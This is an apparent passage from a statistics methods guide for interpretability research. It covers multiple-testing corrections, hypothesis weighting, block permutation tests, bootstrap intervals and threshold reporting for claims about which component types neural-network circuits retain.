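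A family is the group of tests that a correction covers. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain*, a gene-expression study, reported results corrected both within each comparison and across a combined family of 57,594 tests. It also ran its tests with correlations of 0.01 and 0.05. A circuit study could similarly report results corrected within each model and across all models combined, at several assumed correlations.

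### Correcting a list of p-values

Suppose a study tests ten component types and obtains the p-values below. The last two columns are for the weighted procedure in the next section.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit | Weight | p-value / weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | 1.6 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 | 0.4 | 0.010 |
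| 3 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.0051 | 1.6 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.0068 | 1.6 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0085 | 0.4 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.0102 | 1.6 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.035 | 0.0119 | 1.6 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.040 | 0.0137 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.045 | 0.0154 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.050 | 0.0171 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Without correction, six results pass the 5% threshold. Ignatiadis and Huber (2017), in *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing*, set out the standard corrections:

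- Bonferroni divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. Two results pass. This limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, however the tests depend on each other.
- Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. It compares the p-value at rank *k* with 0.05 × *k*/*m*, where *m* is now the number of tests, and finds the last rank that meets its limit. That result and all those above it pass. Here the last such rank is 5, so five results pass, including rank 4, which misses its own limit. The guarantee holds for independent tests but not for every kind of dependence.
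- Benjamini–Yekutieli controls the false discovery rate under any dependence. It divides the Benjamini–Hochberg limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.93 for ten tests. Only the first result passes.

Benjamini–Yekutieli finds fewer effects than Bonferroni in this list, even though Bonferroni gives a stronger guarantee. Bonferroni may therefore be the better choice for a short list of dependent tests. With 720 tests, Benjamini–Yekutieli divides the limits by about 7.2, but it can still find more effects than Bonferroni if many are real.

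Correcting for multiple tests does not fix errors in the individual p-values. A test that ignores correlation between weights may produce p-values so small that they remain significant after any correction. A researcher should first account for the variance inflation caused by correlation, then correct for the number of tests.

### Weighting tests by component size

Hypothesis weighting makes some tests easier to pass and others harder. The researcher gives each test a weight, with the weights averaging 1, and applies Benjamini–Hochberg to each p-value divided by its weight. In the example, five large component types have a weight of 1.6 and five small ones have a weight of 0.4. Five results still pass, but the one with p = 0.034 replaces the one with p = 0.024.

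Weighting tests by component size makes sense only after a correction for size like GOseq's. Tests of large component types may be better at detecting real effects, so size seems a natural basis for the weights. But Ignatiadis and Huber require the covariate to be independent of the p-value when there is no effect. Size bias violates this condition if it gives large components small p-values whatever their function, and the weights would then favour those false findings.

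The weights also must not depend on the p-values they adjust. A researcher can fix them in advance or learn them from other data. *Weighted multiple testing procedures in genome-wide association studies* describes the second approach, which splits the tests into folds and calculates each fold's weights from the others. The folds must be independent, so Ignatiadis and Huber used separate chromosomes as folds for a genetic dataset with 16 billion tests. In a circuit study, the folds would probably have to be separately trained models, and three models provide little data for learning weights.

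Weighting may also reduce the number of effects detected. *Leveraging biological and statistical covariates improves the detection power* compared several covariate-based methods on 61 methylation datasets, and all of them could lose power when the covariate was uninformative.

### Permuting whole blocks

Permutation tests can preserve correlation if they shuffle whole groups of weights. To test LayerNorm in GPT-2, a researcher could calculate a retention rate for each LayerNorm, attention block and MLP block, then shuffle the labels within each layer. A layer has two LayerNorms, one attention block and one MLP block, so there are six ways to choose which two blocks carry the LayerNorm label. Across 12 layers, this gives about 2.2 billion arrangements, and a random sample is enough to estimate the p-value.

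The shuffle keeps each block's weights together and prevents differences in depth from affecting the result. It doesn't correct for size, because it treats a LayerNorm and an MLP block as interchangeable.

To compare two tasks, a researcher can shuffle whole circuits between them. With three circuits per task, there are 20 ways to divide the six into two groups, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 5%. With four per task, it is 1.4%. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* reports a similar limitation for gene experiments, where permuting samples works poorly with about seven or fewer per group.

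### Bootstrap intervals for the enrichment ratio

A bootstrap interval shows how much the enrichment ratio might change with another sample of prompts:

1. Draw a new set of prompts from the original set with replacement.
2. Run the complete discovery method on it, including the choice of cut-off.
3. Calculate the enrichment ratio of the resulting circuit.
4. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

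Resampling individual weights from a finished circuit would be much faster, but it would again treat the weights as independent. For attribution methods, the researcher can store the scores for each prompt and re-average them for every bootstrap sample, which avoids most of the computation. Learned masks must be retrained for each sample, and searches that test edges one at a time also take a lot of compute. The extraction work for *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours.

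For a claim about training runs, the researcher should resample the runs instead of the prompts. Suppose five runs give enrichment ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.4, with a geometric mean of 1.5. Bootstrapping this mean gives an interval of about 1.2 to 2.0, which is too narrow because there are so few runs. A *t*-interval on the logarithms of the ratios allows for the small sample and gives 1.05 to 2.2.

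The bootstrap also fails when the ratio reaches its ceiling. For the Addition circuits in Llama-3.2-3B at the 10% cut-off, almost every bootstrap sample would give a ratio of 10, so the interval would be misleadingly narrow.

### Reporting every threshold

The choice of cut-off can change both the size and the composition of a circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, moving to the next cut-off up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. A graph of each type's retention rate and enrichment ratio at every cut-off would show whether a claim depends on this choice. The graph should also include the maximum possible ratio at each cut-off.

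A permutation test can cover all the cut-offs with a single p-value. For each shuffle, the researcher measures the excess at every cut-off in standard deviations and keeps the largest. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles, counting the real arrangement as one of them, whose largest excess is at least as large as the real arrangement's. Trying more cut-offs automatically raises the excess needed for a given p-value. CAMERA needs no cut-off because it compares average scores or ranks without first selecting a circuit.

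### When the whole network is observed

Some composition claims need no p-value. Ge and colleagues' mask covered every LayerNorm parameter in GPT-2 small, so its 37% retention rate comes from a complete count for that circuit. The claim becomes uncertain only when it extends to something unobserved, such as other prompts, another search or another trained model.

For a description of one circuit, the size of the effect matters more than its statistical significance. The ratio of 1.0015 in the MLP example is negligible whatever its p-value.
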